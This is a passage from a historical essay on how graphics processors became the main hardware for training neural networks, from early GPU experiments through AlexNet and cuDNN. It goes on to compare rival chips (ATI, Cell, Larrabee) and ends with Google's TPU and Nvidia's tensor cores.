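Training moved to graphics processors the next year. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, described training a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Buck had developed Brook, and the other two worked at Microsoft. Microsoft's handwriting recognizers took weeks to train, but Simard and his colleagues had learned to distrust special hardware for machine learning, which they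 wrote "typically ends up in disaster" because it is expensive, soon obsolete and short of software. Graphics cards avoided the first two problems because game players were paying for a new and faster one every year or so.

Steinkraus and colleagues found that, with 1,000 hidden units, or roughly 800,000 weights, a GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as their own program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's math library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast as a well-programmed CPU. With 200 hidden units, the CPU was faster. Part of the reason was that they changed the weights after every digit, so the GPU could not reuse them across a batch.

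An ATI Radeon X800 was 7 times faster than the plain CPU program, but the trained network made about twice as many mistakes. Training makes a huge number of tiny changes to a network's weights, and the card's 24-bit numbers could lose them. Near 0.5, ATI's format could represent numbers only in steps of about 0.000008, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.5 had no effect, even if the program did it a thousand times. Nvidia's 32-bit format had steps more than a hundred times finer. This difference decided whether a card was any use for training, though it could hardly have been noticed in games.

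Many networks that work with images have a different kind of layer, called convolutional. It slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. This takes far fewer weights than a full layer, but it is not obviously a matrix multiplication. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, turned it into one by copying out the patch of image under the filter at each position. Take an image of 3 by 3 pixels with the rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1). A filter of 2 by 2 fits in four positions, and each patch becomes a column of four numbers. Two filters then give:

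```
| 1  0   0  1 |   | 1  2  0  1 |   | 2   5   1  2 |
| 0  1  -1  0 | × | 2  0  1  3 | = | 2  -1  -1  2 |
                  | 0  1  2  1 |
                  | 1  3  1  1 |
```

The first column is the top-left patch, with 1 and 2 above 0 and 1. The first filter adds the top-left and bottom-right numbers of each patch, so its first result is 1 + 1 = 2. This method uses extra memory because the patches overlap. The nine pixels became 16 numbers, with the centre pixel stored four times.

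Chellapilla and his colleagues tested the method on MNIST and, according to OpenGenus, on a second set with 94 classes of Latin characters. Unrolling the convolutions and using a tuned library made the CPU code 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. A GPU program written with pixel shaders was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original CPU code. The GPU was therefore perhaps a third faster than the tuned CPU code, and most of the gain came from rewriting the problem as matrix multiplication, which helped both chips.

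### Larger networks with CUDA

The reported speedups became much larger after CUDA. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, worked at Stanford on deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Published networks of this type had between one and four million weights, and they wanted 100 million. They compared a GeForce GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running at 3.16 GHz, and for the CPU they used the faster of two highly tuned libraries. The times are for training one layer on a million examples, in batches of 192:

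| Layer (inputs × outputs) | Weights (millions) | CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The figures from Raina and colleagues suggest that the speedups rose mostly because the CPU became less efficient on large layers, although they credited the GPU's greater efficiency on large matrices. Between the second row and the third, the number of weights grows by a factor of 8.8. The GPU's time grows by a factor of 7.5, a slight gain in efficiency, while the CPU's time grows by a factor of 31. If the CPU's time had grown only in proportion to the number of weights, the speedup would have been about 19 instead of 68. Something other than arithmetic must have slowed the CPU on the large layers.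 The factor of 70 is therefore not a fair measure of the two chips, although the GPU still took 29 minutes on a layer of that size and the CPU took more than a day.

Raina and colleagues avoided the data-transfer problem that spoiled many GPU programs. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent moving data. (They put the calculation at 0.5% of the time, which must be too low, since it would mean about 20 trillion operations a second, far more than a GTX 280 can perform.) Training changes the same weights a little at a time over millions of examples, so they kept the weights on the card throughout and transferred only new examples, in large chunks. They could train a network of 96 million weights with a design in which each unit takes input from only a patch of the image.

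Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), at a research institute in Lugano, suspected that plain networks with many layers simply needed more training. Most researchers thought that such networks did not train well with back-propagation alone, and had moved on to more elaborate methods. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, the group used the same model of card to train five such networks, with up to 12.1 million weights, on MNIST digits. They stretched, rotated and bent the digits afresh in every round, so the networks almost never trained on the same image twice.

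The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records, set by more complicated methods, were 0.39% and 0.40%. A difference of four or five digits is weak evidence that the plain network was better, but it was clearly no worse, and even that was a surprise. Training took 114.5 hours. Cireşan and colleagues reported that the GPU did the main calculations 40 times faster than a CPU, so the same run on a CPU would have taken around half a year.

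Cireşan and colleagues did not describe the CPU program behind this 40-fold speedup. If it used only one core and no vector instructions, better programming could have closed much of the gap, but probably not all of it. They changed the weights after every image, as Steinkraus had, so the chip had to read 48 megabytes of weights for each digit. That was too much to fit in a CPU's cache, whereas the main part of their GPU program read memory at an average of 115 gigabytes a second.

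Vanhoucke and colleagues at Google showed how much a GPU's measured advantage depends on the CPU program it is compared with. Their plain CPU program took 3.89 seconds to process each second of speech, so the GPU with large batches was almost 200 times faster. They then rearranged the data, used vector instructions and replaced most of the floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, without making the speech recognizer less accurate. These changes cut the CPU's time to 0.36 seconds and the GPU's advantage to a factor of 18. Without batches, the tuned CPU was slightly faster than the GPU.

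### Two gaming cards and ImageNet

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition to recognize objects in photographs. The competition supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Entries could make five guesses for each test image, and an error meant that none of the five was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used other methods. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of several networks, but a single network still had an error rate of only about 18%.

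The network had eight layers, five of them convolutional, and about 60 million weights. Krizhevsky trained it on two GeForce GTX 580s, gaming cards that had cost about $500 each at launch. Going through all the photographs 90 times took five to six days, or 210 to 250 images a second. A forward pass on one image takes about 1.43 billion operations, and training on it takes roughly three times as many. The two cards had a combined theoretical speed of about 3.2 trillion operations a second, enough to train on some 740 images a second. Krizhevsky's entire training program therefore ran at about a third of the cards' peak speed.

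Each graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network and its training data, so Krizhevsky put half of the units on each card and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that memory and training time mainly limited the network's size.

The competition's labelled photographs were as necessary to the result as the GPUs, and so were methods that made training faster and kept the network from memorizing its examples. But people find such methods by trial and error, which GPUs sped up. Without GPUs, one training run would have taken almost two months, even at a conservative estimate of a tenfold slowdown.

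### How cuDNN came about

Google trained some of its largest neural networks without GPUs, on about 1,000 CPU servers. Few universities had that many servers. In 2010, Nvidia and Andrew Ng's group at Stanford began discussing whether GPUs could do the same job. Bryan Catanzaro, who joined Nvidia's research laboratory after finishing a doctorate at Berkeley in 2011, worked on it with Ng's students. In the interview *Working AI*, he said the collaboration showed that three servers with GPUs could replace 1,000 with CPUs.

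Their 2013 paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, described the two ways to get more computing power, adding machines or using faster processors in each. Three machines with several GPUs apiece could train a network with a billion weights in a few days, and 16 machines could handle 11 billion. An ordinary laboratory could afford three such machines. The comparison with Google is between whole systems, including the networks that connect the servers, so it doesn't mean that a GPU was hundreds of times faster than a CPU.

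Catanzaro had been writing a small library of neural network routines for this work, and Nvidia turned it into a product, cuDNN, in 2014. In a talk reported by the Computing Community Consortium (2025), Dally described this as an example of people carrying ideas from publicly funded research into industry, much as Buck had done with Brook.

When *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) introduced the library of the same name, several research groups were maintaining their own GPU code for convolutions. A convolution over a batch of images takes seven nested loops, and its speed depends on 11 quantities, including the sizes of the images, the filters and the batch. Code that is fast for some combinations of these quantities can be slow for others. Krizhevsky's later library, for example, performed well on large batches but poorly on batches of 64 or fewer. The groups also had to retune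 their code for each new generation of GPUs.

Unrolling convolutions into matrices would have avoided most of these special cases, but it required too much memory. In one of Chetlur and colleagues' test layers, the input takes up about 200 megabytes. With 9-by-9 filters, the unrolled matrix would take up about 12.5 gigabytes, roughly the whole memory of the Tesla K40 they used. cuDNN therefore multiplies in tiles, as other matrix programs on GPUs do, and never builds the whole matrix. It works out which pixels belong in each tile while loading them into the chip's fast memory, so the duplicate pixels are stored only there and only briefly.

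The library ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of Krizhevsky's. Its performance was more dependable, though, and at a batch size of 16 it still ran at 86% of its best speed. Caffe, a popular program for building networks, became 36% faster with it. The same code reached 23–35% of the theoretical peak on the K40 and 30–51% on a newer card, the GeForce GTX 980, without any changes by users. With cuDNN and Nvidia's matrix library, a researcher could train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code.

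### The hardware lottery

In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues considered several machine learning methods for their GPU before choosing neural networks. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees, nearest neighbours and others because these needed to access memory too often. Support vector machines were then among the strongest methods for recognizing digits, and nobody had shown that they were worse in principle than neural networks.

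*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this kind of selection its name. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ideas that suit no existing machine can look like failures, which may slow research. Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialized.

Neural networks fit this description in some ways, because for a long time the available hardware did not suit them. Researchers had described back-propagation by the 1980s. Cireşan and colleagues, who called the method "ancient", changed hardly anything about it and attributed their success largely to faster hardware.

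The case that neural networks won unfairly is weaker. Catanzaro had support vector machines running on GPUs by 2008, after CUDA made memory easier to use, so at least one of the rejected methods was tried on the new hardware, and neural networks still overtook it. Matrix multiplication was also the best way to run convolutions on the Pentium, because fetching a number takes more time and energy than multiplying it on almost any modern chip. A method that reuses the numbers it fetches would therefore have had an advantage on most computers anyone was likely to build.

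Nobody can easily check whether a better idea lost because no machine could run it, since such an idea would have produced few good results. On the evidence from 2004 to 2012, GPUs seem to explain the timing of neural networks' success better than the success itself.

### A general chip or a convenient workload?

One could conclude that GPUs never became very general, and that neural networks, their most valuable new workload, happened to resemble graphics. Examples in a batch are independent of one another, as pixels are, and the program does the same arithmetic on all of them with few branches. Oh and Jung could run a network by drawing rectangles. A chip that is good at matrix multiplication needs to do little else well for this workload. *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) reproduces measurements showing that layers the software computed as matrix multiplications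 took 95% of AlexNet's computing time on a GPU and 89% on a CPU.

The experiments before CUDA are the best evidence against that view. If neural networks had been close enough to graphics, the graphics chips of 2005 and 2006 should have run them very well, but those chips were only about 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than a CPU with good software. They lacked a quick way to reuse numbers, something games hardly needed. The programs that Raina's and Cireşan's groups wrote relied on shared memory and on barriers between threads, and Nvidia had not added the barriers for graphics. Newer chips also had far more arithmetic units, so these features do not explain the whole improvement, but without them many of the extra units would have been waiting for data.

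GPUs were therefore general in principle, and efficient at a fair range of regular calculations, before many people wanted them for neural networks. They had already been used for molecular simulations and fluid dynamics. Neural networks contributed most to their general use, but through one narrow operation, matrix multiplication. Although a GPU can run almost any computation, it spends most of its time outside graphics on this operation.

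Neural networks also resemble GPUs partly because researchers adapted the networks to the hardware. Steinkraus and Cireşan preferred to update the weights after every example, but large batches became normal because GPUs run much faster with them. AlexNet was split across two GPUs because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory.

Hardware has continued to shape much newer designs. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Tri Dao and Albert Gu (2024) revised Mamba, a rival to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They restricted its central calculation so that GPUs could do it mainly as matrix multiplication, and the new layer ran two to eight times faster. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could keep researchers from pursuing alternatives such as diffusion models for text, which refine a whole passage in several steps and lack efficient hardware.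 This warning is a conjecture, since no one knows how good those models would be on chips made for them. Dao and Gu's redesign is firmer evidence of hardware's influence, because they gave up some flexibility specifically to suit GPUs.

Researchers can also influence chip makers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to create a market for hardware that is not yet widely available, such as chips that skip the zeros in a matrix, by writing algorithms for it. An early example in software came when Nvidia turned Catanzaro's prototype into a product. By 2014, most entries in the ImageNet competition used GPUs, and Nvidia had a reason to design for neural networks that it had lacked in 2006.

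## Rival parallel processors: ATI, Cell and Larrabee

Nvidia had a programmable chip, game players who paid for it, a language close to C and a promise that old programs would run on new hardware. We can't tell from Nvidia's history alone which of these mattered, because it had them all at once. ATI, Intel and the makers of the Cell processor each had some of them at about the same time, and none of their chips became the main hardware for deep learning.

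### ATI's chips and other companies' software

ATI announced its Stream Computing initiative in September 2006, about six weeks before CUDA. GfxSpeak reported that a financial risk simulation had already run 16 times faster with a GPU, and a seismic study 20 times faster. *The GPU Advances* (Smith, 2006) reported that Folding@home, the volunteer protein project, was about to release its fast version for ATI's X1900 cards.

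AMD, until then mainly a CPU maker, was just completing its purchase of ATI, which Research Money's *ATI developing stream computing systems* (2006) put at $5.4 billion. In November, AMD launched a card for scientists with a slightly modified X1900 chip. Tom's Hardware's *AMD launches "stream processor" accelerator board* gave the chip's theoretical speed as about 375 billion operations a second, close to the 384 billion of the fastest GeForce 8800. The Register (2006) reported that the card cost around $2,600, whereas gaming cards that could run Folding@home cost $400 to $500, according to InternetNews' *Video Cards Become Scientific Calculators*.

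In other respects the chip belonged to the generation before the GeForce 8800, with separate vertex and pixel processors and no shared memory. ATI had already merged the two kinds of processor in the GPU it designed for the Xbox 360, and it did the same in its PC chips in 2007.

The bigger difference was in the software. The card came with Close to Metal, an interface that let programs send machine instructions straight to the GPU's processors. AMD (2006) said that this could make programs up to eight times faster than going through graphics commands, and that more than 60 firms and research institutions were trying out the interface. But AMD left the compilers, debuggers and mathematical libraries to other companies. Marty Seyer, an AMD vice president, argued that for those companies such software was "their business, not a sideline". The argument was reasonable, and the plan might have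 worked if the companies had stayed. PeakStream, a start-up by members of the Stanford group that had worked on GPU computing, was ATI's partner from the beginning. *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?* (Peddie, 2017) recounts that Google bought PeakStream in 2007 and kept its technology inside the company. Intel bought RapidMind, the only toolmaker quoted in AMD's announcement, two years later.

Machine instructions also tied a program to one generation of chips, as on the Silicon Graphics machines. In September 2007, *Hardware and Compute Abstraction Layers for Accelerated Computing* (Doggett and Hensley, 2007) presented AMD's solution, a second, higher layer that did not depend on the particular device, and described the whole plan as "a bottom up approach". AMD then put Brook+, its version of Stanford's Brook language, on top of that layer.

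In August 2008 AMD changed direction again. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ditches Close-To-Metal, Focuses On DX11 And OpenCL* reported that Raja Koduri, chief technology officer of AMD's graphics division, said the time for proprietary systems such as Close to Metal and CUDA had passed. AMD would support OpenCL, a standard for parallel programs that Apple had proposed, and a similar feature of Microsoft's DirectX 11. It planned to rework its tools over the next 18 months, according to HotHardware's *AMD Plans Full Support For DirectX 11 and OpenCL* (2008). *AMD unveils new GPGPU strategy* (De Maesschalck, 2008) reported that AMD also promised to keep improving Brook+. But by 2010 AMD had handed Brook+ over to an open-source project and was recommending OpenCL instead. A laboratory that started with AMD's tools in 2006 would have had to learn three systems in under four years.

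A standard made sense because programmers might otherwise face incompatible systems from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, as MCV's *AMD shelves Close To Metal* pointed out. But Koduri was wrong about CUDA, which Nvidia kept proprietary and neural network researchers adopted anyway. Peddie attributes AMD's weak follow-through to other demands that distracted the company. That fits a firm that had just made a huge acquisition, but Peddie gives too little detail to test the explanation.

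### The Cell and its local memories

Sony, Toshiba and IBM developed the Cell for the PlayStation 3, which went on sale in the same month as the GeForce 8800. It combined one conventional core with eight small, fast cores for arithmetic. At the time, it seemed as promising as a GPU. In a statement in PC Perspective's *Folding@Home on ATI GPUs* (2006), Folding@home named ATI's cards and the Cell together as its new hardware and said it expected performance on the order of 100 billion operations a second from each computer.

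The small cores had no caches. Each had 256 kilobytes of its own memory, the local store, which had to hold both the program's instructions and its data. Dr. Dobb's Journal (2007) explained that caches were left out because they take up chip area and electrical power. A local store also always delivers its data after the same delay, so the designers could keep the core simpler. But a core could not calculate directly on numbers in main memory. The program had to copy them in first and copy the results back out, using direct memory access (DMA), which moves data while the core does something else. Dr. Dobb's Journal compared the experience to the days of DOS, when everything had to fit into 640 kilobytes.

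The calculation y = y + a·x shows how much work this made. Suppose each array has 1,048,576 elements, or 4 megabytes. The programmer can cut the arrays into 256 blocks of 4,096 elements and give each of eight cores 32 blocks. A block of x and a block of y together take up 32 kilobytes. To avoid waiting for every transfer, the core needs two such buffers, so that one can fill while it works on the other:

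```
start fetching block 0 into buffer 0
for k = 0 to 31:
    wait for block k-1 of y to reach main memory
    start fetching block k+1 into the other buffer
    wait for block k to arrive
    compute y = y + a*x on block k
    start sending block k of y to main memory
```

(The sketch leaves out the special handling that the first and last blocks need.) If the programmer forgets the wait before the calculation, the core may use the buffer's old contents without raising an error.

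CUDA programmers also had to fill the GeForce 8800's shared memory by hand if they wanted the extra speed, but a beginner's kernel could read main memory instead. On the Cell, even a simple program couldn't handle large arrays efficiently until the programmer had arranged the blocks and the overlapping transfers.

A program that did all this could run very fast. At the usual 3.2 GHz, the eight cores together could do about 205 billion operations a second, while main memory delivered 25.6 gigabytes, or 6.4 billion numbers, a second. Keeping the cores busy therefore took about 32 operations for each number fetched. Matrix multiplication with 64×64 tiles does 64 operations per number, and each tile takes only 16 kilobytes of the local store. The Cell therefore avoided the memory bottleneck that had slowed matrix multiplication on the graphics cards of 2004.

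Los Alamos National Laboratory chose Cell for Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first supercomputer to sustain a million billion operations a second. IBM made a new version of the chip for Roadrunner, the PowerXCell 8i, with much faster double-precision arithmetic. Koch (2008), in *Roadrunner Platform Overview*, called the machine "a bold but important step toward the future". Its Cells were attached to AMD's Opteron CPUs, so programmers had to pass messages between computers, hand work from the Opterons to the Cells and manage the Cells' local stores.

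That version had no important successor. Sony chose an AMD chip with x86 cores and a GPU for the PlayStation 4 in 2013, the year Los Alamos shut Roadrunner down. Sony sold more than 80 million PlayStation 3s, so low sales can't explain the lack of a successor. A console maker wants every machine of a generation to run the same games in the same way, so it uses the money from later sales to make the same chip cheaper, not faster. PC gamers, by contrast, paid Nvidia for a faster chip every year or so. Sony had also added a separate Nvidia GPU to the PlayStation 3, which did most of the drawing.

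### Larrabee's x86 cores

Intel took the opposite approach and designed a graphics chip around CPU cores. *Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008) described a chip with many small cores that ran x86, the instruction set of ordinary PCs. Hanrahan, who had worked on Brook, was one of the paper's 14 authors.

Larrabee's designers at Intel compared two ways to use the same chip area and power. A standard Core 2 Duo had two elaborate cores and could do 8 vector operations per clock cycle. Ten simple cores based on the Pentium of the early 1990s, each with a vector unit that processed 16 numbers at once, could do 160, but their peak speed on a single ordinary program would be half that of the Core 2 Duo. Larrabee used the second kind of core. Each could switch among four threads and handled branches much as the GeForce 8800 did within a warp. Unlike Nvidia's chip, Larrabee kept all its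 caches consistent automatically, so any core could read what another had written without the programmer having to move the data.

Larrabee did rasterization and blending in software. Only texture filtering kept dedicated circuits, because it would have taken 12 to 40 times longer in software. The drawing program divided the screen into tiles, sorted the triangles by the tiles they touched and gave each tile to one core. A tile of 128 by 128 pixels, with 4 bytes per pixel for colour and 4 for depth, takes up 128 kilobytes, half of the core's 256-kilobyte share of the cache. The core could therefore draw all of the tile's triangles in cache and write the finished pixels to main memory once. Seiler and colleagues calculated that the usual way of drawing would need 1.5 to 7 times as much memory traffic in the three games they studied.

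Larrabee's designers argued for rasterizing in software because games need different amounts of rasterization. It took 3.2% of the time in two of the games but 20.1% in *F.E.A.R.*, which has elaborate shadows, and a fixed circuit large enough for *F.E.A.R.* would mostly be idle in the others. Nvidia had merged its vertex and pixel processors for a similar reason. But that argument depends on how large the idle hardware is. Idle vertex processors had wasted a good part of a chip, whereas an idle rasterizer wastes very little. Tom Piazza of Intel said in September 2010 that a rasterizer "takes so little area for what it does" that there was no reason to make it programmable, according to PC Perspective's *Intel admits Larrabee was 'impractical' and power hungry* (2010).

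Larrabee's published speeds came from simulations. To draw 60 frames a second at 1600 by 1200 pixels, *Half-Life 2: Episode Two* needed about 10 cores running at 1 GHz, and *F.E.A.R.* and *Gears of War* needed about 25. Seiler and colleagues simulated one core and assumed that speed would rise in proportion to the number of cores, though a separate simulation suggested a loss of only 7 to 10% with 48 cores. They did not run the same frames on an existing graphics card. The first chips had 32 cores at 1.2 GHz, equivalent to about 38 cores at 1 GHz, so by these estimates they could have handled all three games. But by 2010, when Larrabee was due for release, those games were at least two years old and it would have had to compete with much faster GPUs.

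Intel announced in December 2009 that Larrabee's chip and software were both behind schedule and that it would not sell the first version as a graphics card. The following month Tom Forsyth, one of the designers, told an audience at Stanford that Larrabee "isn't as cool as we hoped" and that no one would buy it. *The Problem with Larrabee* (2010), from Greg Pfister's blog Perils of Parallel, took two possible causes from this talk, one of which was memory bandwidth. Pfister calculated that Larrabee would need an impossible 1,600 gigabytes a second, but a reader pointed out that Forsyth's figure of 2 bytes per cycle was for each core, not each thread. With 32 cores at 1.5 GHz, that comes to a feasible 96 gigabytes a second. Even so, a core could do 32 operations in the time it took to receive half a number, so it needed 64 operations per number to stay busy, compared with about 15 for the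 GeForce 8800 Ultra.

Pfister was also concerned about the cost of software. Forsyth had said that Intel could write a different drawing program for every game and would have to, perhaps delivering one six months after a popular game came out. Piazza later gave similar reasons, saying that doing everything in software was impractical and that the chip had run into a problem with performance per watt.

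In May 2010 Intel ruled out a graphics card "at least in the short-term". Smith (2010), in *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU, Will Not Bring a Discrete Graphics Product*, concluded that Larrabee had not been competitive in games written for DirectX and OpenGL. But Forsyth recalled that it had the full set of DirectX 11 features and ran hundreds of games, according to PC Perspective's *Intel Larrabee Post-Mortem by Tom Forsyth* (2016). Larrabee was general-purpose in principle but inefficient at drawing graphics.

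Larrabee was much better at arithmetic. At a conference in 2009, a slightly overclocked Larrabee multiplied matrices at a trillion operations a second, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Intel's Fourth Graphics Attempt*. That is about five times the speed Nvidia's improved library had reached on the GeForce 8800's chip, which was three years older. Intel reused the chip in Knights Ferry, a development card for scientific computing, and sold the next version as Xeon Phi. Intel's chief executive had presented Larrabee in 2007 as a competitor to AMD and Nvidia in high-end graphics, but a member of the team, quoted in The Chip Letter's *Intel's Larabee Legacy*, maintained that it "was never primarily a graphics card". Some of its designers may well have seen it that way.

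### Comparing the conditions

| | Nvidia, from the GeForce 8800 | ATI and AMD | Cell | Larrabee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home sales | Over 50 million by early 2008 | Large, as Nvidia's main rival | Over 80 million consoles in all | None |
| Programming | C with a few additions | Machine instructions, then Brook+, then OpenCL | C, with data moved by hand | Ordinary C and C++, tuned for vectors |
| Continuity | CUDA on every new generation | Three systems in under four years | Kept in later versions, then abandoned | Only through Xeon Phi |
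| In games | Competitive | Competitive | Needed a separate GPU | Not competitive |

The comparison is most useful for ruling out simple explanations, since one counterexample is enough. The Cell had huge sales and fast local memory and was used in a famous supercomputer, so these together do not guarantee that a games chip will become a general-purpose processor. ATI had a chip that could do as much arithmetic as Nvidia's and made its announcement earlier, but that was not enough either.

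Larrabee is weaker evidence about ease of programming because nobody could buy it, so Xeon Phi is a better test. Intel sold Xeon Phi mainly on the promise that scientists could recompile their existing programs for it with a single setting, as Perils of Parallel explained in a later post. In practice, they still had to rewrite much of their code to use the vector units well. The chips went into Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2015, but Intel had no games market to help pay for new ones and had given up the line by 2020.

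The cause of Nvidia's success is much harder to identify. ATI offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it sold similar chips to the same customers in the same years. Still, the companies differed in at least three ways: Nvidia's chips had shared memory, Nvidia invested more in software, and ATI was disrupted by AMD's takeover. AMD's later GPUs also had shared memory, yet most researchers stayed with CUDA, which suggests that software mattered more. But by then Nvidia had several years of libraries and trained programmers, so the early hardware difference could still have mattered indirectly.

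Four chips are too few to distinguish between quite different explanations. A company may have needed all four conditions in the table, or it may only have needed to keep one programming system going for long enough, which only Nvidia did. Continuity may also be partly a result of success, because companies tend to drop tools that few people use. AMD's changes of direction, for example, may have resulted partly from its weak position.

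Pat Gelsinger, who had backed Larrabee at Intel, said in a 2019 interview that Nvidia would be a quarter of its size if Intel had stayed with the project. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer quoted by The Chip Letter, replied that Larrabee had been "an unusable disaster" and that Intel lacked the necessary software expertise. Gelsinger is right that the chip was suited to the matrix arithmetic that neural networks would need. But Intel stayed with the design for most of a decade as Xeon Phi, and Nvidia's lead in deep learning still grew.

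## Graphics processors redesigned for AI

By 2015, Google was running neural networks on a large enough scale to justify the cost of a chip built only for them, and it installed one, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in its data centres. Two years later, Nvidia added a unit to its GPUs that only multiplies small matrices. GPUs had become less specialized over most of the previous two decades, and it looked as if AI might now make them more specialized again.

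### Google's chip for finished networks

Google discussed special hardware as early as 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that needed it could run almost free on spare capacity in its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google changed its mind in 2013, after projecting that it would need to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and CPUs recognized the speech. It set out to build a chip that would do ten times as much work for the money as a GPU, and had it in service in 15 months. The chip handled only inference, the running of a trained network, and Google bought GPUs for training.

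Like Clark's Geometry Engine of 1982, the TPU could not fetch its own instructions. A server sent it only about a dozen kinds of instruction, such as "read weights" and "multiply". Control circuits took up 2% of the chip, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers took up a quarter, and memory for intermediate results took up almost a third.

The grid is a systolic array, named after the heartbeat because numbers move through it in regular steps. Each cell holds one weight. At every step, a cell multiplies the number arriving from its left by its weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the new sum down and the original number to the right.

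Take a grid of four cells, with the weights 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row, and two examples, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The first number of each example enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one step later:

| Step | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | |
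| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The bottom row puts out 19 and 22 for the first example and 43 and 50 for the second, which is the correct matrix product. The work moves across the grid in a diagonal wave. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) points out that any number of further examples can follow without a pause, because the weights stay where they are. In the full-sized grid, the chip reads each input once and 256 cells use it, which saves a lot of energy. The TPU had 65,536 cells, each doing a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, for a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second.

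The chip could hold so many cells because they multiplied 8-bit whole numbers. Software first rounds each weight to one of 255 levels, a step called quantization. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and the levels from −127 to 127, a weight of 0.5 becomes 64, which stands for 0.504. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit multiplication can use a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an 8-bit addition can use 1/38 of the area. Quantization doesn't have to reduce accuracy, as Vanhoucke's group had found with its speech recognizer.

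### How large was the TPU's advantage?

Google compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel CPU and one of the two GPUs on an Nvidia K80 card, using six neural networks that represented 95% of the TPU's workload. On an average weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. Its speed relative to the GPU ranged from no faster on one network to 60 times as fast on another. TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as K80 servers.

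Deadlines account for much of this. One network had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. The K80 GPU could do that only in batches of 16, which gave 13,461 answers a second. Batches of 64 gave 36,465 but took 8.3 milliseconds. The TPU gave 225,000 answers a second within the limit and 280,000 without it, so it was about 17 times as fast as the K80 with the deadline and about 8 times as fast without it. Switching among thousands of threads raises a GPU's total output but does little to shorten the wait for a single answer.

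Most of the TPU's multipliers were idle most of the time. To keep them all busy, a program had to use each weight about 1,350 times per fetch from memory. The network with the 7-millisecond deadline ran in batches of 200, so it used each weight only 200 times per fetch, which limited it to 15% of peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues measured 13%. They calculated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed. Specialization had so reduced the resources needed for arithmetic that the TPU still had a large advantage with most of its capacity unused.

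The comparison favours the TPU in some ways. Google ran the CPU programs in floating point, and Jouppi and colleagues admit that 8-bit versions might have cut the TPU's lead over the CPU in work per watt (excluding the host server) from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. They also excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips, whose memory lacked the error protection Google required. Nvidia's later P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's peak. But even a much smaller lead would have worried a company that sold GPUs to data centres.

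### Nvidia's tensor core

In 2017, Nvidia announced its response, the Tesla V100, the first GPU of the Volta generation. It had 640 tensor cores. According to Nvidia's *Volta Tuning Guide*, each one calculates D = A×B + C, where all four letters are 4×4 matrices. The result has 16 entries, each requiring four multiply-adds, so a tensor core does 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, per clock cycle. An ordinary core does one multiply-add per cycle. At 1.53 GHz, the tensor cores together do 125 trillion operations a second, and the chip's 5,120 ordinary cores do 15.7 trillion.

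A tensor core is more efficient mostly because it moves less data and needs fewer instructions for the same arithmetic. To do 64 multiply-adds separately, ordinary cores read three numbers from registers and write one back each time, which makes 256 transfers. A tensor core reads three matrices of 16 numbers and writes one, which makes 64 transfers, and it uses one instruction instead of many.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* called the tensor core "more rigid, less flexible (but still programmable)". The 32 threads of a warp use several tensor cores together to multiply 16-by-16 matrices. Few researchers had to write code for tensor cores, because Nvidia added it to cuDNN and its matrix library.

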